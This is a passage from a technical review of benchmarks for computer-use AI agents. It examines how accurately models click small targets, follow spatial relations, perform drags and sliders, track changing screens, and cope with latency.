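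The audit did not cover ScreenSpot-Pro. Most ScreenSpot-Pro screens show ordinary desktop software, where equivalent controls are rare, so the correction would probably be small and most of Astra's recorded misses are probably real errors.

### Does finding the target still decide success?

In 2025, many researchers thought that locating targets on the screen was the main obstacle. In *MMBench-GUI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on six platforms at four levels, from answering questions about a screenshot to completing tasks across applications. They concluded that general models planned well but lagged in precise interaction, and called precise grounding "a core determinant of task success". Earlier experiments in *OS-ATLAS* supported this view. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks with its own coordinates and 14.6% when a dedicated grounding model supplied them.

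The claim is now much weaker for the strongest models. Fable 5 finds small targets more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 48.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 53.6% on Agents' Last Exam, a computer-use test that OpenAI reports alongside ScreenSpot-Pro.

The evidence still supports the claim for weaker models and for crowded professional software. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash misses nearly three quarters of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets without zooming. Even Astra would make 30 clicks of that difficulty without a miss only about 10% of the time (0.927^30), though an agent can often click again. Ordinary screens are easier. On OSWorld-G, a grounding test with 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshots, MiniMax-M3.1 scored 81.8% with direct clicks, compared with 45.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro. GUI-Lens raised its OSWorld-G score by only 1.5 points.

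Fu and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 with GUI-Lens on three groups of OSWorld tasks, where it scored 86.8% with a limit of 15 steps. Pointer Agent, which uses the same model, scored 78.6%. Better clicking may explain the difference, because Opus 4.7 misses over two fifths of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets with direct clicks. But the two agents also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't test their own agent on these tasks without GUI-Lens.

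### What the instruction gives away

In all these tests, the instruction names the target. In the spreadsheet task, the agent had to work out that it needed the "Descending" option, but a single-screen test would tell it to click "Descending". The tests therefore don't measure planning. They don't measure state tracking either, because there is nothing to remember from one screen to the next. Li and colleagues left planning and execution out of ScreenSpot-Pro to avoid legal risks from the software's licences.

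In a real agent, the planner writes the instructions, and their wording affects how well the grounding model finds the target. *OS-ATLAS* reports that one grounding model, UGround, improved from 73.3% to 81.4% when GPT-4o rewrote the original ScreenSpot instructions in more detail. Vague instructions from a planner could lower the score. Specialists who knew the software well wrote the ScreenSpot-Pro instructions, and reviewers made sure that each one fitted only one target, so scores on that test probably overstate how well models would do with a planner's instructions.

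The target in these tests is also nearly always on the screen. OSWorld-G includes 54 examples in which it is missing and the right answer is to refuse, but GUI-Lens and *ConClick* both leave them out. In real tasks, the target is often in a closed menu or further down the page, and a model that always returns a point will click something else.

Finally, the model gets one attempt and no feedback on what its click did, so point-in-box accuracy can't measure whether an agent would detect a miss and recover. It also treats harmless and harmful misses alike. In an example from *ConClick*, a model instructed to review an invoice clicks "Pay now" instead of "Review details", and the test scores that the same as a click on blank space.

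## Tests of spatial relations, dragging and continuous controls

Most single-screen tests name the target and ask for one click. Real work also involves targets described by position ("the icon to the left of Save"), drags between two points, and controls such as sliders that must be set to a particular value. Researchers published five tests of these skills in 2026. The best scores on four of them range from 32% to 64%. The fifth covers every kind of web control, and its lowest scores include those for column borders and sliders. None of the five includes Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

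### One screenshot, two instructions

*GUI-Primitives*, from August 2026, has 994 instructions in 497 pairs. The two instructions in a pair share a screenshot and a landmark but specify different relations, so each has a different correct element. A model that always clicks the most prominent element gets only one of the two right. The instructions test seven relations: left or right, above or below, inside or outside, same row or same column, nearest or farthest, position in a list, and fully visible or partly hidden. Of the instructions, 290 use real desktop screenshots. The other 704 use screens drawn by a program, including all those for "inside or outside" and "visible or hidden".

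One drawn screen has two "Reset" buttons, one fully visible and one partly covered by a dialog. One instruction asks for the visible button and the other asks for the covered one. The researchers plotted the clicks of four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, and all four clicked the covered button both times. Each model therefore scored one out of two, although its clicks give no evidence that it used the wording that distinguished the two instructions.

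The researchers tested 19 models, the commercial ones in May 2026. Opus 4.7 did best, at 31.3% on the full set and 32.4% on 185 instructions that five people had checked. GPT-5 reached 26.5%, and the rest were mostly small open models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models would probably do better, because scores on this test tend to rise with scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, where GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of Opus 4.7. That correlation is based on only ten models, though, which is too few to estimate how much better.

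People chose the right element 96.9% of the time. Their task was easier because they picked between two given boxes, while the models had to find the target on the whole screen.

### What counts as a failure to locate

The table pools the clicks of all 19 models. The "other candidate" is the correct element for the twin instruction. The last column counts only clicks that landed on one of the two candidates, so guessing would give 50%.

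| Relation | On the target | On the other candidate | Outside both | Right, given a hit on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82% |
| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90% |
| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90% |
| Nearest or farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89% |
| Same row or column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 73% |
| Visible or hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55% |
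| Inside or outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 55% |

The researchers conclude that most failures come from locating the candidates rather than misunderstanding the relation. The strongest models provide the best evidence for this. On the 185 checked instructions, Opus 4.7 hit one of the candidates 62 times and chose the correct one in 60 of those, a rate similar to people's.

But a model that clicks outside both candidates may still have located the landmark. In 28% of Opus 4.7's failures on these two-way choices, the click landed on or right beside the landmark, as when it clicked the "replace" button instead of the element above it. In these cases, the model seems to have found the landmark but not applied the relation. In a quarter of the pairs that Opus 4.7 failed, it gave almost the same point for both instructions, which also suggests that it ignored the relation. In their error analysis,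 the researchers describe such cases as a failure to combine the elements with the relation word, which is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion.

Other clicks may be confident choices of a third element. On one real screenshot, the models were told to click the button nearest to a sidebar entry and, in a second instruction, the icon farthest from it. All four plotted models clicked in the top toolbar both times. They may have failed to find the sidebar entry or misjudged the distances. The researchers did not record which elements the outside clicks hit. *ConClick* found that most wrong clicks land on real controls, so many of these probably did too.

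Some of those third elements may also fit the instruction. For example, a toolbar usually has several controls in the same row as "Paste", but the test accepts only one. The annotators judged 185 of 196 sampled instructions unambiguous, but someone choosing between only two boxes is less likely to notice a third answer.

Near misses don't reliably show that a model chose the right element, either. The researchers also counted a click as loosely correct if it fell within two target diagonals of the target's centre. On the drawn screens, the listed models scored 62% to 76% by this rule, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models chose the right element but clicked slightly off it. The typical drawn target covers 1.3% of the image, so the rule accepts clicks up to about a fifth of the screen's diagonal away. The median distance between the two candidates is 18% of the diagonal,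 so a click on the wrong candidate can count as loosely correct.

The last column of the table also overstates the models' accuracy, because it counts only clicks that hit a candidate, and models are more likely to do that on easy screens. When the researchers counted every click within one diagonal of a candidate's centre, the four scores of 82% to 90% fell to between 69% and 77%. Scores for "inside or outside" and "visible or hidden" stayed near 50%. Those two relations appear only on drawn screens, and the "inside" set uses only four landmarks, so the result may not carry over to real software.

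### Marking the two candidates

The researchers drew a numbered mark on each candidate and asked the model to choose one by number, to separate finding the candidates from choosing between them. This is an oracle experiment because the marks show the model where the candidates are.

| Model | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 10% | 52% |
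| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

Guessing between two marks scores 50%, so the gains of 35 to 57 points for the first three models support the researchers' reading less strongly than they seem to. Only GPT-5 clearly understood the relations once the candidate locations were marked. OS-Atlas-7B did no better than chance, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only slightly better.

Opus 4.7's 40% is harder to explain, because without marks it chose correctly in 60 of its 62 hits. The marks may have confused it. They did hurt Qwen2.5-VL-7B on list positions, where its score fell 32 points from 81%. The experiment therefore supports the explanation that one of the four models can't find the candidates, but leaves the cause unclear for the other three.

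The researchers also prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about the relation before clicking. It named the relation correctly but still gave the wrong coordinates, and its score rose by only half a point.

### What a drag demands

In a drag, the agent presses the mouse button at one point, holds it while moving, and releases it at another. If the errors are independent, a model that places each point correctly 80% of the time gets both right 64% of the time.

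The starting point also decides what the drag does. In a spreadsheet, dragging from the middle of a cell selects a range. Dragging the small square at the cell's lower-right corner copies its formula, and dragging the border between two column headers changes a column's width. A selected shape on a slide has eight handles for resizing and another for rotating. These starting points can be a few pixels apart, and each triggers a valid operation, so the software shows no error when the agent grabs the wrong one.

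Sliders also require arithmetic. Suppose a slider runs from 0 to 200 along a 400-pixel track, and the agent has to move it from 50 to 120. It has to read the scale, work out that 70 units are 140 pixels, find the handle, and drag it 140 pixels to the right.

A person does none of this arithmetic, because they can watch the number change as they move the handle and stop when it is right. An agent usually picks the start and end points from one screenshot and sees the effect only in the next. *ShowUI-π* (2025), which trains a model to produce the whole path of a drag, criticises earlier tests for recording only the start and end points and not what changes on the screen in between.

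Agents can often avoid dragging, for example by triple-clicking to select a paragraph, but *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) found that 50 of the 361 OSWorld tasks need at least one drag. An agent that failed all 50 and passed everything else would score 86.1%, almost exactly Claude Fable 5's score on OSWorld-Verified. The match is surely a coincidence, but an agent can score well on short tasks and still be seriously weak at dragging.

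### Selecting text, resizing shapes and drawing

Liao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clicking*, tested text selection alone. Their benchmark, ScreenDrag, appeared in January and has 5,333 examples from Word, PowerPoint and PDF readers. (*ShowUI-π* uses the same name for a different benchmark.) They measure three things:

- how often the model drags at all;
- how many words away from the correct ends its selection starts and stops, on average;
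- how often it selects exactly the right words, which usually requires both points to be within 3 pixels of the correct ones.

Models often clicked when they should have dragged. Anthropic's computer-use agent dragged in only 47.4% of cases, but in 96.9% once the system prompt said that a drag was needed. The researchers count exact selections only among the cases where the model did drag, and on that measure the agent scored 18.1% without the hint and 16.6% with it. Across all examples, its success rate nearly doubled, from about 9% to 16%, because the hint made it drag more often but no more accurately.

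The best existing model, ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B, selected the right words in 20.0% of its drags. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents typically missed each end of the selection by about ten words. Dense pages were harder for almost every model because neighbouring words are closer together.

Bout and colleagues cover more kinds of drag. Their June test has 250 private examples in each of four groups, and a drag succeeds if its start and end points both land in the accepted boxes.

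| Model | Selecting text | Selecting cells | Sliders | Resizing and rotating | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.6% | 37.2% | 57.2% | 8.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2% | 28.0% | 45.6% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| Holo3 35B | 20.8% | 34.4% | 14.4% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 1.6% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, trained on DragOn data | 33.2% | 13.2% | 62.8% | 32.0% | 35.3% |

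The scoring is stricter than real software. Suppose the instruction is to widen a 400-by-200-pixel picture by a quarter, using the handle on its right edge. The accepted box is 20 by 10 pixels, centred 100 pixels to the right of the handle. Releasing the mouse 8 pixels too low gives the correct width but counts as a failure. Bout and colleagues also turned off Claude's extended reasoning, which could affect its performance on instructions such as "increase the width by 30%".

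Overly strict scoring doesn't explain most of the failures, though. When the researchers enlarged the accepted region to 15% of the slide's dimensions, Opus 4.7's score on resizing and rotating rose only from 8.8% to 16.0%, because most of its errors were large.

For *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first gave GPT-5.4 nearly 200 tasks. In office work, the largest source of error was turning a decision into the right mouse action, and complex actions failed far more often than clicks. Their benchmark, CUActSpot, appeared in May with 206 hand-made examples of clicking, dragging and drawing, such as tracing the outline of a tree's reflection. The examples cover ordinary controls, text, tables, drawing canvases and photographs. The model's points must fall in the accepted regions, in the right order where order matters. Some examples also have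 forbidden regions, so a model can't succeed by clicking everywhere.

GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 63.6%. It did best on tables (87.5%) and worst on text (43.8%) and photographs (47.6%), although some of these groups have only about 30 examples. The best open model, OpenCUA-32B, reached 52.5%.

GPT-5.4 scores 63.6% on CUActSpot and 25.7% on DragOn because the tests differ in their tasks and scoring. CUActSpot includes many plain clicks and accepts any point in a fairly generous region. If a task asks the model to drag a circle outward from its centre, for example, any point on the circle will do. DragOn has only drags and accepts only points in a small box around one location. Neither score is a good estimate of how often an agent's drags succeed in practice.

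### Sliders, splitters and column borders

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) lets an agent look at the result of a drag and try again, as it could in a real task. The test has 2,910 short web tasks, 30 for each of 97 interface components. Each task centres on one component, and the agent has 20 steps to complete it. A script checks the final state. A person needed 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds on average.

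Most components are now easy. With plain screenshots and coordinates, Gemini 3 Flash completed 85.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 83.8%. The lowest scores include many components that people operate with one or two movements:

| Component | Agents' success rate | Steps a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resizable table columns | 24.4% | 1.7 |
| Splitter between two panes | 38.3% | 1.3 |
| Slider with two handles | 39.9% | 1.9 |
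| Adjustable meter | 46.5% | 1.6 |
| Transparency slider | 50.0% | 1.5 |
| Cards on a project board | 52.1% | 1.4 |
| Dropdown list drawn by the browser | 53.1% | 1.4 |
| Items dragged between two lists | 56.9% | 1.7 |

The success rates are averages across six models and four interfaces, and they vary widely by interface. On drag-and-drop tasks, agents succeeded 72.1% of the time with the accessibility tree and a screenshot, 57.4% with a screenshot alone, and 29.7% with Browser-Use, a framework that acts mainly through the page's underlying structure and can't reproduce many real drags. The 24.4% success rate for column borders may therefore be low partly because some tools can't perform the movement. The dropdown's low score may also reflect the harness more than spatial ability, since some harnesses can't capture menus drawn outside the page.

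By contrast, on sliders and other continuous controls, agents succeeded 56.2% of the time with plain screenshots and 53.8% with the accessibility tree. Knowing exactly where the slider is didn't help, so the hard part is setting its value.

For example, in one run GPT-5.4 mini was told to drag the meter for "Server B" to 42% in a table with three rows. It chose the right row at once and moved the bar. But the range from 0 to 100% was only about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel changed the value by about one percentage point. The agent overshot and undershot, made smaller and smaller adjustments, and ran out of steps at about 28%. Models that give positions on a grid from 0 to 1000 could also miss an exact value however well they judged the distance, because on the test's 1280-pixel-wide screen one grid unit is 1.28 pixels, or about 1.3 percentage points.

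Other failures look similar but have different causes. In a task to drag "Editor" from one list to another, GPT-5 mini grabbed the row above and moved "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" but never put "Admin" back. In a task to reorder a column of cards, GPT-5.4 mini misread the reference picture, treated the cards as already in order, and never tried to drag any of them.

Guan and colleagues classified 8,864 failed runs and attributed 20.2% to setting a continuous value wrongly and 4.3% to failed drags. Their program initially assumes a cause based on the component, so it counts a failed slider task as a calibration error unless the record of the run contains evidence of another cause. The 20.2% therefore partly reflects how many slider tasks the benchmark contains. Their comparison of seven difficulty ratings, which they assigned when they designed the tasks, is a better guide. The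 precision that a task required predicted failure best, with a correlation of 0.44, while the need to tell similar elements apart had a correlation of only 0.09.

### Too little practice or too little spatial ability

Models have been trained on far fewer drags than clicks. *OS-ATLAS* has over 13 million elements to click, while the largest public set of drags before DragOn had 161,000. If models struggle with dragging because they have had too few examples, more examples should fix the problem.

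Training on drags helps a lot. Liao and colleagues took two small models that were good at clicking and trained them on 161,000 text selections, mixed with a tenth of the original click data. The smaller model's exact selections rose from 16.3% to 38.1%, and the larger one's from 10.3% to 33.1%. Both models then dragged every time they should have, and they clicked about as well as before. Bout and colleagues raised Qwen3.5 35B's score from 2.3% to 35.3% with their 3.5 million training tasks. Holo3, which has the same architecture but more training in computer use, reached 23.2% without those tasks.

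The ScreenDrag result is more convincing than the DragOn result. Liao and colleagues generated their training data automatically from web pages and academic papers, but tested on documents they collected by hand. In DragOn, the training and test examples come from the same generators and follow the same rule about where to release the mouse, so some of the improvement may come from learning that rule.

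The variety of the data also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary controls, then added text, tables, canvases, photographs and human demonstrations one at a time. Its CUActSpot score rose from 14.8% to 37.1%, whereas adding more data of a single kind soon stopped helping. Further training on clicks in common software raised their final model's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 26.3% to 41.5% but made it worse at other tasks, lowering its CUActSpot score from 44.4% to 36.5%.

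There is also evidence that more training isn't enough. Models trained on millions of screenshots still fail instructions such as "above X" in *GUI-Perturbed*, and fine-tuning on 25,000 examples gave worse results there than on 6,500. The researchers suggest several causes, including the way models encode images and positions and a lack of training data aimed at spatial relations, but say their experiments can't separate them. Step-by-step reasoning recovered part of the lost performance, so at least some of the spatial information is reaching the model.

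The gains from drag training also leave models far from reliable. The best trained model on ScreenDrag still gets more than 60% of selections wrong, and on dense pages it succeeds only 22.9% of the time. In DragOn, Qwen3.5 35B reached only 13.2% on selecting cells after training on about a million spreadsheet tasks, well below Opus 4.7, which had no such training. More training might close these gaps, but the cell-selection result shows that a large number of examples doesn't guarantee it.

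On balance, lack of training explains much of the trouble models have with dragging, since training on a modest number of examples doubled or tripled their scores and stopped them from clicking when they should drag. The evidence that it also explains trouble with spatial relations is weaker, because *GUI-Primitives* tested only methods that need no training. For sliders, a model may most need to see the value change while it drags.

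Zhang and colleagues also tested whether broader training helps in whole tasks. GPT-5.4 planned every step on OSWorld, and different models turned its instructions into mouse actions. With their own model, the system completed 42.4% of the tasks, compared with 37.7% with GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. This difference is only suggestive, because chance alone can shift each figure by two or three points with roughly 360 tasks. But GUI-Owl-1.5-8B showed no visible advantage, even though it scores 71.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of clicking small targets, and their model scores only 26.3%.

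## Tests of following a screen as it changes

Single-screen tests end with the first action. In a real task, that action changes the screen and the agent has to continue from there. It needs to notice whether the action worked, remember what the screen no longer shows, and find its targets again after they move. In a July 2026 test, the best model put screenshots from the same task in order about two thirds of the time. When researchers added aids to agents, a running summary of progress helped more than a check on each click. Targets that keep moving are a separate problem, because an agent can take ten seconds or more to act on what it has seen.

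### What a screenshot leaves out

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) divides the state of a desktop into five parts: the visible picture, hidden application state such as the clipboard or keyboard focus, saved files, running programs, and the context of the task, including any corrections from the user. A screenshot shows only the first part directly. A single character in the title bar may be the only visible sign that a file is unsaved, while a blinking cursor changes the picture without any meaningful change in state.

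The agent's own actions also move targets. If it deletes the first email in a list, the remaining emails move up a row, and a second click planned from the old screenshot deletes the wrong one.

An agent that doesn't notice a failed action tends to repeat it. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), a small model's failed runs were much longer than its successful ones and repeated actions far more often. Other failed runs ended when the model declared the task done.

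### Putting screenshots in order

Pillai and colleagues recorded people doing office work on Linux in about 15 applications. In their first test, a model receives three screenshots labelled A, B and C and has to put them in chronological order. The screenshots can be seconds or minutes apart, so the model has to reason that, for example, a document is empty before someone edits it. In 105 of the 463 cases, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to reject it and order the other two. This mimics an agent seeing the wrong file or an old window. The model isn't told whether a case contains an unrelated screenshot, so a random guess is right about 8% of the time.

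The table shows results for eight models at their higher reasoning setting, with the task instruction included. Kimi K2.6 ran without reasoning.

| Model | Three related screenshots: correct order | Outsider: spotted | Outsider: spotted, and other two in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.0% | 96.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.5% | 92.4% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.7% | 97.1% | 51.4% |
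| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 33.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.9% | 87.6% | 46.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.6% | 27.6% | 15.2% |
| Holo 3.1 | 28.2% | 21.0% | 13.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.9% | 81.0% | 41.9% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best scores in any setting, with 65.1% for three related screenshots and 65.7% for cases with an outsider. With the images alone, the four commercial models averaged 53.5% over all cases and the four open models averaged 30.6%. More reasoning changed scores by at most 4.5 points.

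Models find it much easier to recognise that a screenshot belongs to other work than to put screenshots in order. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the unrelated screenshot in 102 of 105 cases, but ordered the remaining two correctly in 54 of those 102, slightly better than chance. Gemini ordered them correctly in 68 of 101. Including the task instruction improved models' scores at identifying the unrelated screenshot by an average of 6.9 points, but slightly lowered their scores when all three screenshots were related.

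Some models also tended to repeat the order in which the screenshots arrived, answering A, B, C. The researchers shuffled the labels so that this was the right answer no more often than any other order. If wrong answers were random orders, about one in six would be A, B, C. The commercial models were close to that, at 13% to 20% of their errors, but the share was 38% to 46% for GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3. The reverse order made up only 2% to 6% of those two models' errors. Screenshots in an agent's history always arrive in the right order, so a model that repeats the order it is given could seem to follow events without understanding them.

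The three strongest models did worst on recordings in which something changed partway through, such as a late cancellation. With images alone, Opus 4.8 ordered 33.5% of these correctly, compared with 52.2% overall. Agents on OSWorld 2.0 also did badly when requirements changed during a task.

The test is harder than an agent's normal work in one respect, because an agent already knows the order of its own screenshots. But the scores are somewhat inflated, since the researchers allowed up to three retries and kept the best result. The scores are better evidence of how well models understand changes on a screen than of how often agents lose track of where they are in a task.

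### Working out which action happened

The second test shows a model the screen just before and just after one action. The model must identify the action as a click, drag, scroll, text entry or key command, and give its details. Pillai and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed actions and false alarms. The best scores were 0.96 for clicks, 0.95 for text entry, 0.76 for drags, 0.72 for scrolls and 0.66 for key commands.

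Details were harder. The best model named the exact key combination in 46.4% of cases, and the best result for typed text was 84.4%. Shortcuts are hard to identify partly because some barely change the screen. Saving a file can change just one character, so a model that sees only the two pictures has little evidence of which keys were pressed.

An agent has an advantage over a model taking this test because it knows which action it sent. It still has to judge whether the action had the intended effect, and weak recognition of drags suggests that it will sometimes mistake a failed drag for a successful one. But the test is cleaner than real use, because reviewers kept only 1,550 of 2,732 pairs, dropping those where the second picture didn't clearly show the effect of one action. Agents often have to act on such unclear pictures, when an application is still loading or a notification covers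 the result.

### Four types of failure

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* looks at what goes wrong during whole tasks. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and had another AI model label its failures with four types:

- **Cognitive failure:** the agent misunderstands the goal or the next step, assumes that a failed action succeeded, or stops too early.
- **Misread state:** it misjudges the visible screen, for example by believing that a dialog is open when it isn't.
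- **Unseen operation:** the right action is behind a menu or a shortcut, and the agent doesn't find it. One agent that needed to create a bookmark folder pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which only shows or hides the bookmarks bar.
- **Grounding error:** the agent intends the right visible target and misses it.

The mix of problems depended heavily on the test. On 316 OSWorld tasks, the judge found unseen operations in 67.1% and grounding errors in 27.5%. On 50 tasks from WebForge, a web benchmark, the figures were 8.0% and 70.0%. The researchers attribute the difference to the interfaces, since desktop programs hide commands in menus, while web pages show their controls but pack many small targets together. On AgentNetBench, which scores single actions on recorded screenshots, misread state was the most common problem, at 45.1% of actions.

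These shares don't show what the bottleneck is. One task can have several labels, and the label for cognitive failures covers practically every failed task in OSWorld. The agent completed 18.3% of the OSWorld tasks, and the judge found cognitive failures in 82.6% of the full set. The label therefore can't show which failures better planning would prevent. WebForge is even less informative because the agent completed only one of its 50 tasks.

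### Adding past screenshots

The main experiment gave the agent a visual memory. At each step, the system searched a library of earlier runs on other tasks for similar situations and added their screenshots to the prompt. The researchers compared adding whole screenshots with adding only the part of the screen that the earlier action had changed. Their full method also limited the search to runs with similar subtasks and used a detector to block proposed actions when the run seemed to have gone wrong.

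| OSWorld tasks | No memory | Whole screenshots | Cropped screenshots | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 18.3% | 20.4% | 25.8% | 27.2% |
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 67.1% |
| Misread state | 73.1% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 32.3% |
| Unseen operation | 67.1% | 78.8% | 60.3% | 52.5% |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | 36.1% | 32.1% | 22.5% |

With whole screenshots, the agent made fewer errors of understanding but more errors of action. It completed only about seven more tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

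The researchers think a full screenshot of an old task distracts the model from the relevant element because it contains hundreds of irrelevant ones. In one task, the agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide. Without memory, it guessed that the option was in the Slide menu. With a full screenshot from a similar task, it correctly decided to click an icon in the right sidebar but gave the wrong coordinates. With a cropped image of the icon, it clicked the right place.

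That example also suggests another explanation. Under the study's definition, an agent that goes to the wrong menu has not made a grounding error, even if it clicks inaccurately. Suppose an agent picks the right target in 40 of 100 tasks and hits it three times in four. It completes 30 tasks and makes 10 grounding errors. If memory raises the number of right choices to 60 and clicking accuracy stays the same, the agent completes 45 tasks and makes 15 grounding errors. Fixing one stage can therefore increase failures at the next, because more runs reach it.

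Both explanations probably apply. Cropping removed clutter but kept the hints, and grounding errors fell from 36.1% to 32.1%, so clutter caused some of them. They stayed above the 27.5% of the agent without memory, as we would expect if the hints led the agent with memory to the right target more often. Misread state fell from 68.3% to 32.3% only with the full method, which both changed the search and added the detector, so we can't tell which change was responsible. On WebForge, where grounding errors were most common, neither whole screenshots nor the full method raised the completion rate above 2%.

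### A critic that checks each action

Another approach is to check an action before it happens. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do this alongside the agent. Each step works as follows:

1. The critic compares the last two screenshots and updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved, such as having opened a folder and found it empty.
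2. The agent reads the summary and proposes an action.
3. The harness draws an X on the screenshot at the proposed coordinates.
4. The critic identifies the element under the X, predicts what the action would do, and judges whether that serves the instruction.
5. If the critic approves, the harness carries out the action. Otherwise the critic names the type of error and explains it, and the agent revises its proposal.

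The X matters because models are poor at relating coordinates to a picture. When the researchers trained the critic without it, the success rate of one agent, Qwen3-VL-32B, on a web test fell from 25.3% to 20.8%. A critic that relies on the agent's stated intention will approve "click Save" even when the coordinates point at Delete, so the researchers hid that intention in 30% of the training examples.

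| Test | Qwen3-VL-32B alone | With critic | Gemini 3 Flash alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArenaLite-v2 (web) | 13.0% | 25.3% | 30.5% | 45.5% |
| AndroidLab (phone) | 44.2% | 51.5% | 58.0% | 61.6% |
| WindowsAgentArena (desktop) | 35.7% | 38.0% | 35.8% | 44.2% |

Lee and colleagues then tested the two parts of the critic separately on the web tasks. Gemini 3 Flash completed 30.0% of them with neither part, 35.1% with only the check on each action, 42.9% with only the summary, and 45.5% with both. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 13.5%, 21.4%, 23.4% and 25.3%. The check added only two or three percentage points once the agent had the summary. That gain doesn't come only from better clicking, because the critic also looks for errors such as stopping too early.

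On this test, losing track of progress seems to have hurt these two agents' results more than clicking in the wrong place. Repeating work is especially harmful because the test allows only 15 steps, so the summary might matter less with a more generous limit.

A critic can also hurt performance, as when GUI-Critic-R1, an earlier critic trained for phones, lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score on the web tasks from 30.5% to 22.1%. Critics can also slow an agent down. Lee and colleagues' critic raised Qwen3-VL-32B's average time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds, compared with 11.5 seconds for the summary alone.

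### Clicking where the button used to be

Slower steps cause errors as well as delays when the screen is changing. In one task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agent has to select the Deluxe Suite at a Paris hotel on a travel website. A pop-up offering $88 off drifts around the search results and blocks them until the agent closes it. In one run, the pop-up was at the upper right in the first screenshot, the lower left in the next, and the middle right in the one after. Each time, the agent clicked where the screenshot showed the Close button, but the pop-up had already moved.

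An agent can read a screenshot correctly, choose the right coordinates for it, and still miss a moving target. If a Close button 30 pixels wide drifts sideways at 50 pixels per second, a click aimed at its centre hits only within 0.3 seconds of the screenshot. An agent that takes eight seconds to respond clicks 400 pixels behind the centre. More accurate grounding wouldn't help, and a single-screen test would score the click as correct.

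*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls such an action stale: it was valid on the screenshot that the agent saw, but the screen changed before the click arrived. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) distinguishes four ways in which timing can fail:

- the evidence disappears before the agent sees it;
- newer evidence is available, but the agent decides from an older screenshot;
- the decision is right when the agent makes it and wrong by the time the application receives the action;
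- the action arrives after a deadline.

A faster model helps an agent meet a deadline, but the agent needs more frequent observation to catch a message that vanishes between two screenshots. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* proposes a harness that monitors the screen continuously and selects when to show it to the agent, instead of taking one screenshot after a fixed delay.

Extra reasoning before each click lengthens the delay between seeing and clicking, so an agent that thinks longer about a moving target is more likely to miss it. OSWorld 2.0 argues that no amount of extra reasoning can make up for this delay. That claim is too strong, because in the paper's own runs Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and went on to the checkout.

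### Where the time goes

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) measured how long each stage of a step takes. They ran Agent S2, a framework with separate planning and grounding models, on 37 OSWorld tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the planner. The table shows the range of averages across applications.

| Stage | Share of task time |
|---|---|
| Planning the next action | 49–59% |
| Reflecting on the last action | 16–45% |
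| Finding the target's coordinates | 3–6% |
| Looking up similar tasks at the start | 1–9% |
| Taking screenshots | 1–4% |
| Carrying out actions | 1–2% |

Planning and reflection together took 75% to 94% of the time. Coordinates go out of date because the agent usually spends far longer deciding what to do than locating the target. These shares don't measure which stage causes failures. Grounding is quick because it uses a small model that processes one screenshot and writes about 12 tokens, but its answer can still be wrong.

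Agent S2 also gets slower during a task because it sends its whole history to the planner at every step. Late steps can take three times as long as early ones. In one example, the agent took all 50 of its steps and more than 40 minutes, about 48 seconds per step, to set up a restricted user account. An agent took 12 minutes to change two paragraphs to double spacing, which takes a typical person under 30 seconds. Agents also took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as Abhyankar and colleagues judged necessary.

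The accessibility tree gives exact positions, but generating it took between 3 and 26 seconds, so on a moving interface those positions could be wrong by the time the tree was ready.

Newer systems are faster but still much too slow for the pop-up. *PastForward* (2026) timed an agent running on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra phone across 17 tasks. On average, each step took 2.6 seconds for the model to read its input, 6.0 seconds to write its answer, and 2.5 seconds from the action to the next screenshot. According to *GUI-JEPA* (2026), a benchmark on live devices found averages of 2.6 to 10.6 seconds per step for models with about 8 billion parameters. The times of these small models can't be compared directly with those of large models in data centres.

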